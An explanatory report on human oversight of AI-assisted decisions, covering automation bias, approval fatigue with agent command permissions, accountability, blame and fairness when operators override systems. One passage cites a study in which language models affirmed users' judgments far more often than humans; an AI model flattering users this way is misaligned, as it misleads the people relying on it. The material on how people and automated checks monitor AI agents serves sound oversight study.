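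Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer of an AI that was about 76% accurate. After they also saw an explanation, they were more confident but were right 48.8% of the time.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to decide on. They valued the explanations but accepted about as much advice as before. An explanation may therefore draw an operator's attention away from the evidence. A link to the record of an unpaid debt would probably help a loan officer more than a paragraph about why debts matter.

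### Confidence displays and warnings

Showing the system's confidence is one of the easiest ways to help operators notice errors, because the figure takes only a moment to read. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were truthful, with help from a model that was right 90% of the time. They could see the model's accuracy and its confidence in each answer, but they were right only 76% of the time. People are generally poor at detecting lies, so they had little to add to the model's judgment. Experts in another field might use the same display better.

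A confidence figure also has to stay accurate when the system fails. The heart-sound AI's 96% came from earlier validation and was badly misleading by the second block. If a fault in the input data makes a model both wrong and confident, the display will discourage operators from checking the cases that most need it.

Warnings are just as easy to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified images or other items with help from a biased AI. In two of them, people followed bad advice less often when told the AI's error rate or simply that it could be wrong. In the third, the warning did not stop people from following bad advice while the AI was present, but they copied its bias less when they later worked alone. A warning is worth the small effort, but it applies to every case and doesn't show an operator which recommendation is wrong.

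### Judging before seeing the advice

Making people form their own view first is a kind of "cognitive forcing", a term for design features that make operators think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such features can reduce over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such research, also lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects, though results across all methods were mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several versions in AI-assisted writing and found few significant differences in over-reliance between them.

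Low confidence may have contributed to the failure in the heart-sound trial. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, each extra point of confidence in a person's first answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation. Forming a first judgment does little to protect people from wrong recommendations if they doubt that judgment. Operators might therefore benefit from regular feedback on how accurate they are without the system, although the trial did not test this.

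This remedy takes a lot of time because the operator has to assess every case in full. If a loan officer needs ten minutes per application without the score and six with it, judging first adds four minutes to each, or 160 minutes a week at 40 applications a week. Sterz and colleagues note that people are also less willing to accept a system that makes them think first.

In return, operators keep practising, which may help preserve their skills, and the organisation gets better data. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Average accuracy alone can hide both kinds of change. The paper describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators made correct biopsy recommendations 69.8% of the time before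 seeing the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards. It could be that almost no decisions changed, or that good and bad changes almost cancelled out.

### Planted errors

People are worse at finding things that rarely occur. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When only 10% of the images showed such cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. A majority vote among seven people missed even more.

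An operator of a very accurate system is in a similar position, since errors are rare. One remedy is to plant errors for the operator to find. Epping and colleagues tried a version of this on a commercial platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the real images. People also labeled practice images, mixed in with the real ones, and received feedback on them. They missed fewer cancerous cells when the researchers had them appear in half of the practice images rather than 20%.

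Planted errors also show whether an operator is still paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or more training. (Using planted errors as a formal test of the whole arrangement is a separate matter.)

Planting errors can add considerable work. If a system is right in 99% of 1,000 cases, a deployer would have to add 100 cases with planted errors for operators to see mistakes in 10% of cases, which means 10% more cases to review. Making half of the cases wrong would take 980 added cases and nearly double the workload. The deployer must also make sure that no planted error takes effect if the operator accepts it.

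Planting too many errors could lead operators to expect them. They may then catch more of the system's errors but also overturn more right answers, much as people in the student experiments raised more false alarms when cancerous cells were common. If the system is right 99% of the time, the second effect can easily outweigh the first. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring operators is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to judge operators' performance.

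### Fewer and better-chosen reviews

Operators who are often asked for approval can stop paying close attention to what they approve. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless.

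Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run, and 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after more than 50 requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to make the automated check the default. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands. Players of a browser game about approving such commands did better but still missed one threat in three, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*.

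Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work. They may read plans more carefully than commands because they see fewer of them, or they may have stronger opinions about plans. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting people review a complete piece of work instead of each step, enforcing breaks, and rotating people between tasks. Breaks and rotation take up staff time, but they don't depend on people noticing that they are tired.

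A deployer can also send operators only the uncertain cases. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) proposes two thresholds. The system decides cases above the higher threshold or below the lower one, and a person reviews the rest. In the paper's simulations, widening the range sent for review eventually added little accuracy. A bank that automates only the clearly good applications needs one threshold, for example approving those with an estimated probability of default below 0.10. Article 22 of the GDPR would restrict automatic refusals of the worst applicants.

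How much to check depends on how long checking takes and how much time a missed error wastes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through an example in which fully checking a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Full checking saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 minutes divided by 600). The paper tested its predictions on an AI reviewer, which caught every error when it checked everything. If a person catches only 30% of errors in the same time, the threshold rises to 15%.

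The main danger of selective review is that nobody checks the cases in which the system is confident but wrong. Ordinary checks on some of the unselected cases reduce this risk. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on food benefit payments in the United States. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it by combining this with ordinary review.

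Operators can also defer to the system even when its confidence is low. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when its first choice was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when that choice was wrong.

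It may therefore be better to hide the advice at first only in the cases that the system refers to a person. The evidence for having operators judge a case before they see the advice is mixed, but doing so selectively takes much less time. The loan officer would spend an extra 32 minutes a week if she did this for 8 of her 40 applications, compared with 160 minutes for all of them.

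## Assigning responsibility for a joint decision

Even a well-supported operator will sometimes follow wrong advice. Suppose the courier complains, and the bank discovers that a stranger's debt raised the score. The loan officer can say that the system recommended declining and that the screen hid the debt's date. The team manager can reply that officers are free to override the recommendation. The bank can blame the provider for a model that gives one old debt so much weight, and the provider can answer that it only sells advice and told the bank to have a person check every case.

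All four could be telling the truth. Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of technology, called this the "problem of many hands" in 1996. When many people contribute to a computer system, it becomes hard to tell what each of them is responsible for.

Providers of AI tools often respond to the risk of mistakes by pointing to the operator's discretion. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. Northpointe acknowledged that the tool could make mistakes and advised staff to "override the computed risk as appropriate". Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made a similar argument about a tool that helps staff choose which reports of child neglect to investigate. They expected few, if any, unintended harms because workers were willing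 to use their own discretion.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the reverse, where the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control without the protections that normally prevent a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up, which caused a stall. The pilots needed to lower the nose to recover, but the controls gave neither of them any physical sign of what the other was doing. At very steep angles the computer rejected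 the sensor readings and the stall warning stopped, so whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

The French investigators listed several causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this plane.

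Elish argues that the rules encourage this distribution of blame. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. A failed handover therefore doesn't count as a malfunction, which leaves pilot error as the only explanation. US regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, although software now does most of the flying.

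The pilots did make a serious mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover. The concept is useful for comparing an operator's share of the blame with their share of the control, but it does not clear the operator. It also describes public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and not legal liability. (The drone experiment found a different mismatch, in which people with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash.)

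Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident. A refused loan rarely makes the news, so in the courier's case it is more likely that nobody takes the blame.

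Managers can have more control over a decision than either the operator or the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor describes excessive workloads, insufficient training and some local managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides. A job seeker put in the wrong category would naturally blame the adviser they met.

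### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 policy documents on the oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green's argument against them runs as follows:

1. Governments permit algorithms in serious decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
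2. This condition protects the public only if people can do what the policies expect, such as noticing errors and correcting bias.
3. Most evidence suggests that they cannot. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, usually for the worse, and some overrides increase racial disparities.
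4. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. They make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift blame onto low-level operators.
5. Institutions should therefore have to justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would publish its reasons for adopting the algorithm, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and could not use it until the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it.

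The third premise is well supported, though not always true. Green cites a study in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of their tool's errors. People with more time and authority might also do better than the operators in most studies.

The fourth premise needs separate evidence, because it concerns what oversight policies do to institutions. Two court cases that Green discusses provide some. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing, and both courts relied on the judges' discretion over how much weight to give a score. The Wisconsin court acknowledged that the risk tool COMPAS was imperfect. But an agency might have adopted a flawed tool even without a promise of oversight, so it is harder to show how often agencies adopt flawed tools because of such promises.

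One reply to Green is that weak oversight still catches some errors. Catching one wrongful refusal in four is worthwhile for applicants, provided the person reviewing them doesn't make too many good decisions worse. But Green doesn't want to abolish oversight or ban governments from using algorithms. The dispute is over whether agencies should have to show beforehand that oversight works, as Green proposes, or critics should have to show that it has failed, as is usually the case now.

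Democratic approval also suits a public agency better than a bank. A financial regulator could review the bank's evidence instead, but regulators have limited staff, and the bank could use the regulator's approval to deflect blame, just as it could use the officer's signature.

There is also a good case for keeping an identifiable person who answers for each decision. Elish considers it reasonable to hold humans accountable because machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. In Bovens's terms, a forum needs an actor it can question. A published report about the scoring system would not explain why the bank believed that particular debt was the courier's. Somebody with the power to correct the file has to open it and explain.

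This is compatible with Green's proposal, because one person can take on more responsibility without reducing another's. The officer can answer for how carefully they read the courier's file, while the head of lending answers for whether officers in general can catch the model's errors. It is a mistake to treat the officer's signature as settling both questions.

### How accountability changes behaviour

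Operators may check the advice more carefully if they know they will have to answer for a decision. Psychologists began testing this in the 1990s, in research for NASA on cockpit automation.

The experiments started from evidence that people defer heavily to automated aids. In Skitka's *Automation*, 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid. The aid missed six of 100 events. Students who had it overlooked an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the researchers had told them that the aid was fallible and their other instruments were always right. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall (88.67 against 83.68), which makes their deference easy to miss.

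Making people accountable reduced their errors with automated aids in some conditions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), found less automation bias when they made participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In a later experiment, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were made accountable.

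Professional pilots were harder to influence. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a flight-simulator study in which imposing accountability made no significant difference to performance. Whether pilots already felt accountable did matter. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise links feeling accountable for how one uses automation to more checking and fewer errors. The researchers did not create this feeling, so careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. A bank that adds "you are accountable for this decision" to its screen should not expect the message to improve experienced staff's performance much.

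What people have to answer for also matters. A bank could hold the loan officer answerable for results by counting how many of their borrowers default. But defaults reveal only wrongful approvals, so the officer could lower the count by refusing more people like the courier. In the laboratory, holding people answerable for accuracy worked partly because the researchers could see every kind of error.

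The bank could instead hold the officer answerable for their reasoning. Before anyone knew how the loan turned out, the officer would explain what they had checked and why it did or did not outweigh the score. This covers refusals as well as approvals. But a fluent writer can give a convincing reason for a decision when they really just followed the score, so reviewers would need to compare the reason with the file.

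Public pressure over results can also increase compliance without improving decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive elections. Just before a vote, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who failed to appear in court or were arrested again changed little.

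### Why operators comply

The bank requires officers to give a written reason only when they override the system, which discourages overrides. Officers are also discouraged because an override leaves their name on a decision that nobody else recommended.

A simple model separates the two effects. Let $q$ be the probability, in the officer's view, that the recommendation is wrong. Let $F$ be the personal cost of following wrong advice, $V$ the personal cost of overriding right advice, and $w$ the cost of writing a reason for an override. An officer who cares only about these costs will override when

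$$qF > (1-q)V + w, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{V+w}{F+V}$$

| Situation (invented costs) | How sure the officer must be that the advice is wrong |
|---|---|
| Equal blame, no written reason ($F=10$, $V=10$, $w=0$) | 50% |
| Equal blame, reason for overrides only ($F=10$, $V=10$, $w=2$) | 60% |
| Less blame for following, reason for overrides only ($F=4$, $V=10$, $w=2$) | 86% |
| Less blame for following, same paperwork either way ($F=4$, $V=10$, $w=0$) | 71% |

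Most officers also care about the applicant, so real thresholds would be lower. But the last row shows that requiring officers to give reasons for agreeing with the system, as well as for disagreeing, solves only part of the problem. Managers also have to treat a bad approval and a bad refusal alike, whether or not the officer followed the system.

### Bail judges and the protection of a recommendation

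Organisations usually introduce predictions and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell whether a recommendation changes decisions by informing people or by protecting them from blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a case in Kentucky where the two were introduced separately.

After an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, who decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer could tell the judge whether a checklist rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new state law added a recommendation that judges not require money from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but the method of calculating risk stayed the same. If recommendations affected judges only by telling them the predicted risk, this one should have changed their decisions very little.

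Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law, using as the comparison group high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 50%. Some of the increase could have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk rating. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the rating in about 80% of cases, and concluded that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with no risk factors who faced minor charges, whose low risk must have been obvious already.

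Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a visible mistake less damaging for the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the error, but nobody can tell whether a person in jail would have behaved well outside. A judge who followed the state's recommendation could share the blame with the legislature. Albright also cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Those calls came partly because the bail had gone against a risk assessment.

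The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because court records do not show what judges feared. Judges may also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature. Paperwork is a less likely cause, since a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", over the phone. Albright's abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website describes the mechanism more broadly, as a change in the cost of certain decisions, and does not mention liability.

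Protection from blame is not always harmful. In Kentucky, it made judges more willing to take lenient decisions they might otherwise have avoided out of caution. A recommendation to approve could do the same for a loan officer who worries about defaults. But whoever sets the recommendation then has to answer for it. The Kentucky checklist gave defendants up to 24 points, and the state recommended leniency for everyone below 14. The same predictions could have supported a cut-off of 4, which, according to Albright, would have matched what judges were already doing.

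The bank makes a similar choice when it turns the courier's estimated risk of 0.31 into "decline". The model estimates the risk, but somebody at the bank decided how much risk was too much. That person should not be able to shift responsibility for that decision onto the model or the officer.

### Naming people and keeping records

Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight does not arise by accident, so organisations have to assign people to it explicitly. For the courier's loan, the assignments might look like this:

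| Person | Answers for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's product lead | How well the model works for self-employed applicants, and whether the bank knows its limits | Test results and instructions |
| Head of lending | The decision to use the system, and the score that triggers "decline" | Approval documents and tests of officers |
| Team manager | Time per case, and how the team treats overrides | Caseloads and reversed decisions |
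| Loan officer | Reading the file and acting on what it showed | Record of the screen and the officer's reason |

Naming someone as responsible for a decision is useful only if that person has the power to change what they answer for. If a bank names a team manager who cannot hire anyone or reduce the caseload, it only shifts the blame from the operators to someone else who cannot fix the problem.

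An investigator also needs to know what the officer could see at the time. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a European Commission forum, lists what an organisation should be able to show after a clinician overrides an AI recommendation, including the information and confidence score on the screen, the model version, and whether the clinician could still intervene. Another contributor, Royce Priem, points out that some of this exists only at the moment of the decision. If the bank updates its model and redesigns its screen in March, nobody can later reconstruct what the officer saw in February unless the system saved it.

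The officer's reason also needs to be recorded before the outcome is known, or it can change to fit the result. If each reason takes two minutes to write, an officer who handles 40 applications a week and overrides four recommendations would spend 8 minutes explaining only the overrides, or 80 minutes explaining every decision. Asking for a reason in a random quarter of all cases would take 20 minutes and would not make overriding a recommendation more work than accepting it. Most overrides would then have no recorded reason, so the bank might ask for full reasons whenever an applicant complains and accept that some will be reconstructions.

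### Appeals and second reviewers

An appeal gives the courier a chance to correct the file and the bank rare evidence about wrongful refusals. Whoever hears it should start from the documents, not the score, and be able to reverse the decision. They also need a way to report the misplaced debt to the credit bureau and the provider, or the next applicant with a similar name could have the same problem.

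Green warns that appeals put the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed. Many of them lack the means to appeal or do not know that they can, and the remedy may come too late. If the courier needs the van on Monday, an appeal that succeeds six weeks later is little use. A low number of appeals is also poor evidence that decisions are good.

A second reviewer can catch errors before they do harm. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, where the second person sees the first one's decision, from parallel review, where both judge independently. Parallel review keeps the first decision from influencing the second person but takes more work, since both have to do the whole job.

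The rule for combining their judgments matters as much as their independence. Take the earlier operator who corrects 30% of a system's errors but overturns 5% of its right answers, and so lowers its accuracy from 90% to 88.5%. Suppose the bank adds a second with the same abilities, and the two make their mistakes independently:

- If either can override the system, they catch 51% of its errors but overturn 9.75% of its right answers. Accuracy falls to 86.3%.
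- If both must agree to override, they catch only 9% of its errors but overturn just 0.25% of its right answers. Accuracy rises to 90.7%.

So a second reviewer can make decisions worse. Requiring both officers to agree to an override is more accurate in this example, but it leaves 91% of the system's errors in place and takes away each officer's power to override alone. Real reviewers would also make some of the same mistakes as each other, because they see the same file and often the same score. If each assumes that the other is checking carefully, the two together may do less checking than one reviewer would alone.

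### When records become surveillance

Records kept to make decisions accountable also describe the people who made them. The EDPS recommends that auditors examine how far operators depend on a system. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the tool's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS also suggests "awareness checkpoints", short tasks during the working day that test whether operators are paying attention and track their attention over time.

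If officers think the bank may use such data to rank them by speed, hesitation or number of overrides, they will tend to do whatever stands out least in the log, which is usually to agree quickly with the system. Performance measures can defeat human review, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but managers set targets for the number issued, and many staff processed them without proper review.

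The log can also protect the officer, because a saved copy of the screen is the best proof that the debt's date was missing from it. The bank could therefore keep detailed records but restrict their use. Auditors might study patterns across a team, and open an individual officer's records only after a complaint or a serious error. Officers should be able to see their own records and add corrections. These limits make it harder to spot a careless officer early, so the bank would have to rely partly on planted errors or ordinary supervision.

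### The people around the operator

Officers who fear surveillance through the log are also less likely to tell a colleague about a mistake. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that oversight depends on this kind of relationship. On this view, professionals develop expertise through dealings with colleagues, the system's developers and the people whom decisions affect, rather than having it independently and applying it to a machine.

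Banks expects AI to weaken relationships among colleagues. A precise-looking score can make it seem unnecessary to ask anyone else's opinion, and people who ask less often may become less willing to hear criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than humans did on average. This is weak evidence about the loan officer, because the study concerns chatbots and a credit score contains no flattery. The more general worry about scores replacing conversations applies to both chatbots and credit scores.

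Professionals and developers also need each other's knowledge. Officers know that couriers earn more before Christmas, and developers know whether the model accounts for the month. Banks draws on work by Pakarinen and Huising, who describe professionals helping to curate data, monitor models and fit them to their profession's values. At the bank, this might mean a monthly meeting where officers bring cases they found odd and the provider has to report what it changed.

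Banks's essay sets out a theory but does not test whether such meetings lead to better decisions. Some related evidence comes from courts. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges vary widely in how closely they follow risk assessments, and organisational influences help explain why professionals resist them. Organisational influence also mattered in the Polish employment offices, where an adviser's willingness to override depended partly on the local manager.

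The relationship with the decision subject is the easiest to neglect, because the officer can refuse the courier without speaking to them. Yet the courier is the most likely to know that the debt belongs to someone else. A two-minute phone call before the refusal might have settled the matter, if the officer had had time to make it and their manager had considered it part of the job.

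## What happens to fairness when operators can override the system

Letting operators override a system can make decisions fairer or less fair. A loan officer can approve a courier whose file wrongly includes a stranger's debt, but a prejudiced officer can refuse self-employed applicants who have good scores.

Lawmakers tend to count on human oversight to make AI-assisted decisions fairer. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find three arguments for this in the literature. People can correct a system's bias. They can be held accountable for unfair results, which a system cannot. They can also consider someone's circumstances, as when a teacher learns that a failing student has been caring for siblings. The argument about correcting bias is the easiest to test, and the results so far conflict.

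### A fair AI and a discriminatory one

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on this question. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The experiment had three stages:

1. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in the two countries acted as applicants. They had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, which stood in for job performance. They also received a loan of 100 units (worth 4.30 euros), which grew to 300, and could repay as much or as little of it as they liked.
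2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it graded men well above women and Germans somewhat above Italians.
3. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, to hire or to lend to. Of the 1,411, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the discriminatory one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

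The professionals saw all six characteristics of each applicant, and those with an AI also saw its grades. The researchers told the AI users which kind they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Despite the warning, there was no measurable difference in how often professionals followed the two AIs or how fair they rated them.

They didn't follow either of them much. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and tossing a coin would have achieved 50%. This cost them money:

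| Average result | Hiring: correct sums | Lending: repaid per 100 lent |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Professionals with the discriminatory AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Always following the fair AI | 61.2 | 114.9 |
| Always following the discriminatory AI | 64.8 | 119.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. The last two rows may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants.

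Making the AI fair also made it less accurate. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), an earlier conference paper on the experiment, reports that the models' accuracy was 0.917 for lending and 0.913 for hiring with gender and nationality included, and 0.845 for both tasks without them. The researchers removed the two attributes after software that corrects for bias failed to give satisfactory results for both at the same time. This is a crude fix, because a model that uses income can still favour men if women in the data earn less.

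### What the two AIs did to the gaps

Without AI, the professionals tended to choose women over similar men and Germans over similar Italians. These preferences came mainly from the HR professionals, since the bankers showed neither preference when they decided alone.

The gender gap disappeared with the fair AI. With the discriminatory AI, the preference for women became a preference against them, and Italians were also disadvantaged. The fair AI did not reduce the nationality gap, because German professionals still preferred Germans even though the AI ignored nationality.

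The longer report's breakdown by gender makes the reversal look less general. Male professionals switched from favouring women to favouring men, but the effect on female professionals was weaker. In one passage, the report describes gender discrimination across the whole group as lower with either AI than without, because the discriminatory AI's bias towards men offset the professionals' preference for women. So a biased system can make the overall numbers look more equal if its operators have the opposite bias. An employer can't rely on that, and the same AI would increase discrimination where recruiters already prefer men.

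It is odd that an AI with so little influence could remove a gender gap. The gap may have been small to begin with, or a screen that marks gender as irrelevant may remind people not to use it, whatever grade it shows. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

The setting was artificial. The task of adding up numbers was not much like a job, the sums of money were small, and no rejected applicant could complain. The AI also displayed a plus sign next to "male", which a sensible employer would not show recruiters. But the result is more worrying because the bias was so visible. The professionals knew that the AI took gender and nationality into account and could see it doing so, yet their choices still moved in its direction. A loan officer who sees only a score of 0.31 is much less likely to notice a bias.

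### Following the advice that fits

Researchers had long suspected that people use advice selectively. In online experiments that Ben Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019, laypeople estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Showing them an algorithm's risk score led to higher estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) later tested "selective adherence", meaning that people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. They found it in a Dutch experiment with 904 participants, and it made no difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find it in a further experiment with 1,345 civil servants, conducted shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest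 that the scandal had made officials more careful.

The Joint Research Centre experiment supports only part of this idea. According to the conference paper, professionals overrode the fair AI in favour of applicants they preferred, and followed the discriminatory AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. But their stated preferences affected their choices about as strongly with either AI as with none, so the AI neither strengthened nor weakened their biases. This is some reassurance for anyone who fears that accurate, unbiased predictions will help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely.

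If the system's advice triggers the bias, an employer might be able to help by changing how the screen presents that advice, but if recruiters are equally biased without the system, the employer has to address how they choose. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, many saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

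*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows in a formal model that when a biased person makes the final decision, leaving group membership out of a prediction may fail to reduce the final gap between groups, and may increase it. Suppose that Anna and Ben have identical qualifications and a gender-blind model predicts 60 correct sums for each. A recruiter who wrongly believes that women do worse lowers Anna's figure to 55. If the model had used gender and still predicted 60 for both, the recruiter would have had less reason to adjust either figure, because the prediction already took gender into account. In the paper's laboratory experiment, predictions that used gender reduced the average gender gap in decisions.

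How overrides affect fairness depends on what the data contain. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the model that used gender favoured men and shifted decisions towards them. Using gender to score real applicants may also be unlawful, so hiding it from the recruiter is usually safer.

### Recruiters who could not see gender

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. The search results leave out names, photos, dates of birth and gender. Since 2023, an AI system has also offered the recruiters a list of 100 candidates for each job, which they may use or skip.

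Kaya and Bogers, one of whom works for Jobindex, analysed 58,765 of these jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Among the available candidates, they divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. For the AI alone, they took as many candidates from the top of its list as the recruiter contacted.

| Candidates | Women-to-men ratio | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's top candidates | 0.699 | All 58,765 |
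| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 | 21,695 |
| Contacted by recruiters who consulted the list | 0.854 | 37,070 |
| … of whom came from the AI's list | 0.791 | 37,070 |
| … of whom came from the recruiter's own later search | 0.876 | 37,070 |

On these figures, recruiters were fairer to women than the AI was, and recruiters who consulted the AI were the fairest. Kaya and Bogers report a difference of 0.063 between recruiters with and without AI, but the figures in the table differ by 0.041 (0.854 minus 0.813). The 0.063 is the difference between 0.876 and 0.813, which concerns only the candidates that recruiters found in their later searches.

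Even the difference of 0.041 may have little to do with the AI. Recruiters decided when to consult it, often based on the job's industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the two groups of jobs were not alike. The AI's own lists show this. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters consulted it and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies a ratio of roughly 0.68 in the jobs where they did not, though ratios do not average exactly. The consulted jobs therefore already had a ratio about 0.03 higher before recruiters selected any candidates, which could account for most of the 0.041.

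Better evidence that the recruiters corrected the AI comes from a comparison within the same jobs. In jobs where recruiters consulted the list, the ratio was 0.710 among its top candidates and 0.791 among the people they contacted from it. The recruiters' choices closed over a quarter of the gap to parity.

It is unclear how the recruiters did this. Kaya and Bogers suggest that they may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not, but that is hard when the screen hides gender. CVs do contain clues, such as a women's football club. Perhaps the recruiters judged people on their experience, while the AI had learned from earlier decisions, made when recruiters could still see names and photos. Kaya and Bogers suggest this history may have caused the AI's bias.

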